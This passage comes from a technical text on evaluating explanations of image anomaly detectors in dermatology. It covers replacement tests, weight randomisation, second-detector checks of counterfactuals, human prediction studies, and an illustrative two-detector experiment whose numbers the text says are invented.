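Suppose editing the highlighted region clears the flag in 58% of cases, compared with 11% for random regions and 35% for regions chosen by people. The heatmap then identifies regions that affect the detector's output and that a viewer would often miss. If editing the highlighted regions also cleared the flag in only 35% of cases, the heatmap would still beat chance but might add nothing to what the doctor can see. The size of the fall in the score also matters, because almost any edit can clear a flag when the score was only just over the threshold.

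This test does not work for some flags. If ink and a ruler are each enough to trigger the flag, replacing only one of them won't clear it. If the whole photograph is blurred, no single region is responsible. If the detector flagged the image because a familiar feature was missing, the new skin may clear the flag by adding that feature, whatever it replaced.

The program that fills in the removed region can also put the evidence back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the background is removed, the program fills it with more snow. A program trained on clean lesion photographs is unlikely to add ink, but it might continue an ink stroke that runs beyond the marked region.

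### Changing the detector and keeping the image

An explanation of a detector should usually change when the detector does. A common check, used by Adebayo and colleagues, is therefore to replace a network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes. In a Mahalanobis detector, the stored means and covariance matrix are also parameters, so the check should alter them too.

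The thermometer example shows how an explanation can fail this check. Suppose the correlation between the readings becomes −0.9 instead of 0.9. The score at (2, 0) is still 21.05, but when the first reading is 2, the expected second reading is now −1.8 instead of 1.8. Integrated gradients from the mean still gives (21.05, 0), but a counterfactual changes. With the first reading fixed at 2, the second must now fall to −0.81 to clear the flag, instead of rising to 0.81.

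A weight-randomisation check is informative only if the evaluator makes two comparisons. The first is between maps from detectors trained in the same way from different starting weights, which shows how much maps vary when the decision rule stays roughly the same. The second is between the detector's decisions before and after randomisation, to confirm that they changed. Networks with random weights still rate blurred photographs as more novel than sharp ones, so an explanation based on blur might correctly stay the same. Passing the check proves little, because a map can change with the detector and still be wrong.

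### Checking a counterfactual with another detector

A counterfactual succeeds when the detector it was made for classifies it as normal, so only a second detector can provide some evidence that the image looks normal. The second detector should be trained on the same normal images but work differently, for example by measuring reconstruction error instead of distances between features, because similar networks may share weaknesses.

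The test should use only original photographs that both detectors flag as out-of-distribution. Suppose the second detector accepts 95% of familiar photographs. If it also accepts 90% of the counterfactuals, the edits have probably removed something that both detectors treat as unusual. If it accepts only 10%, most of the edits probably work because of a peculiarity of the first detector.

The counterfactuals could still be faithful despite that second result. If the first detector responds to an invisible pattern of pixels, a counterfactual that removes the pattern correctly explains its decision. The second detector tests whether the edited image is normal, not whether the edit shows why the first detector flagged the original.

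### Predicting new decisions

If an explanation conveys the detector's rule, people who study examples with explanations should predict its later decisions better than people who study the examples alone. To test this, one group of participants would see photographs and whether the detector flagged each one, and a second group would also see the explanations. A third group would see explanations made for a different detector, to control for the effect of having more to look at. All three groups would then predict the detector's decisions on new photographs without explanations.

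The choice of new photographs largely determines what the test can show. If the detector agrees with common sense about what looks odd in 90% of them, participants can predict 90% of its decisions without using the explanations. The set should therefore include many photographs where the detector and common sense disagree, such as photographs with obvious black ink that the detector accepts. Participants could also predict whether the detector would accept a flagged photograph if someone removed the ink, which tests their understanding of a single decision.

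People could fail this test even if the explanation is faithful, because a correct heatmap can be hard to read. Success is better evidence, but it shows only that people learned enough of the rule to predict the model's decisions on these photographs.

### A design that separates the detector from the image

An explanation method that always marks what looks odd is the hardest kind to recognize as faulty. Its explanations agree with human annotations, convince doctors, and are right whenever the detector happens to respond to the same thing. An experiment can expose the fault by applying the method to two detectors that respond to different things in the same images. The following design illustrates this, using only invented numbers.

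Each image contains a coloured disc and a grey figure in random positions. In the training images, the disc is red and the figure is a square. There are 100 test images of each of four kinds: those with a green disc, those with a star in place of the square, those with both changes, and those with neither. Because colour and shape change in different places, a heatmap can distinguish them, which it could not do for a green seven.

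The colour detector receives only a count of the pixels of each colour, so it can't respond to shape if the star and the square have the same area. The shape detector receives a greyscale copy, so it can't respond to colour if the red and the green are equally bright. Withholding the information is more reliable than training a detector not to use it. A version with real photographs could recolour objects as Anthony and colleagues did with the colour charts.

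The first step is to confirm that the detectors behave as intended. The table shows the percentage of images that each one flags.

| Image | Colour detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 5 | 5 |
| New colour | 95 | 5 |
| New shape | 5 | 95 |
| Both changes | 95 | 95 |

The images with both changes are the important ones, because both detectors flag nearly all of them, but for different reasons. The next table shows which object each of three kinds of heatmap highlights more strongly, again in percent. In the first column, each image has one change, and the heatmap explains the detector that responds to that change.

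| Heatmap | One change: highlights the changed object | Both changes, colour detector: highlights the disc | Both changes, shape detector: highlights the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the detector | 94 | 90 | 12 |
| Marks what looks odd | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| Random | 51 | 52 | 49 |

With one change, the heatmap that marks oddities does slightly better than the faithful one, so an ordinary known-cause test would rank it first. With both changes, the heatmap that marks oddities highlights the green disc whichever detector it is supposed to explain. The last two columns differ by 78 points for the faithful heatmap, 2 for the one that marks oddities and 3 for the random one. With 100 images, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 9 to 14 points, so only the faithful heatmap's difference is clearly above zero.

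Errors are also easier to interpret here than a high Clever Hans score, which either the detector or the heatmap can cause. The shape detector receives no colour information, so a heatmap that attributes the detector's flag to the green disc must be wrong. In the few flagged images with neither change, neither object is new, so a heatmap that strongly highlights one shows that strong highlighting alone is not evidence of a new object.

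Two more detectors would make the test more demanding. The first could add the two scores with adjustable weights, and colour's share of the attribution should rise with its weight. The second could learn from images in which red discs always appear with squares and green discs with stars. It should then flag a red disc beside a star, although both objects are familiar. An explanation that highlighted only one of them would miss the reason for the flag, which is the unfamiliar pairing.

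A method that passes can track how simple detectors decide. It may still fail on a large network in a clinic, just as the same attribution methods gave different results for Kuturin and colleagues' two detectors. Evaluators would then have to run the replacement test with the clinic's own detector and photographs.

### Which test answers which question

None of these tests can identify the physical cause of the photograph's unusualness. Finding that cause requires changing something outside the computer. If the doctor suspects a dirty lens, someone can clean it and photograph the lesion again. A second photograph taken without cleaning the lens is a useful control, because a small change in lighting or angle might also clear the flag.

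The table shows which tests help answer each of the four questions that an explanation of a flag may address. "Yes" means that a good result supports an answer to the question but does not prove it.

| Test | Why this class? | Why the high novelty score? | What differs from the training data? | What caused the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion, on a classifier trained with masked inputs | Yes | No | No | No |
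| Replacement with normal content, compared with random regions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random parameters | Can only count against an answer | Can only count against an answer | No | No |
| Two detectors with crossed changes | No | Yes, for the method in general | No | No |
| Comparison with a planted or annotated cause | No | Only if the detector is known to use it | Yes | Only if the annotation records it, as a technician's diagnosis does |
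| Counterfactual checked by another detector | No | No | Partly | No |
| People's predictions on new inputs | Yes, if they predict classes | Yes, if they predict flags | No | No |
| Correcting the suspected cause and recording again | No | No | Partly | Yes |
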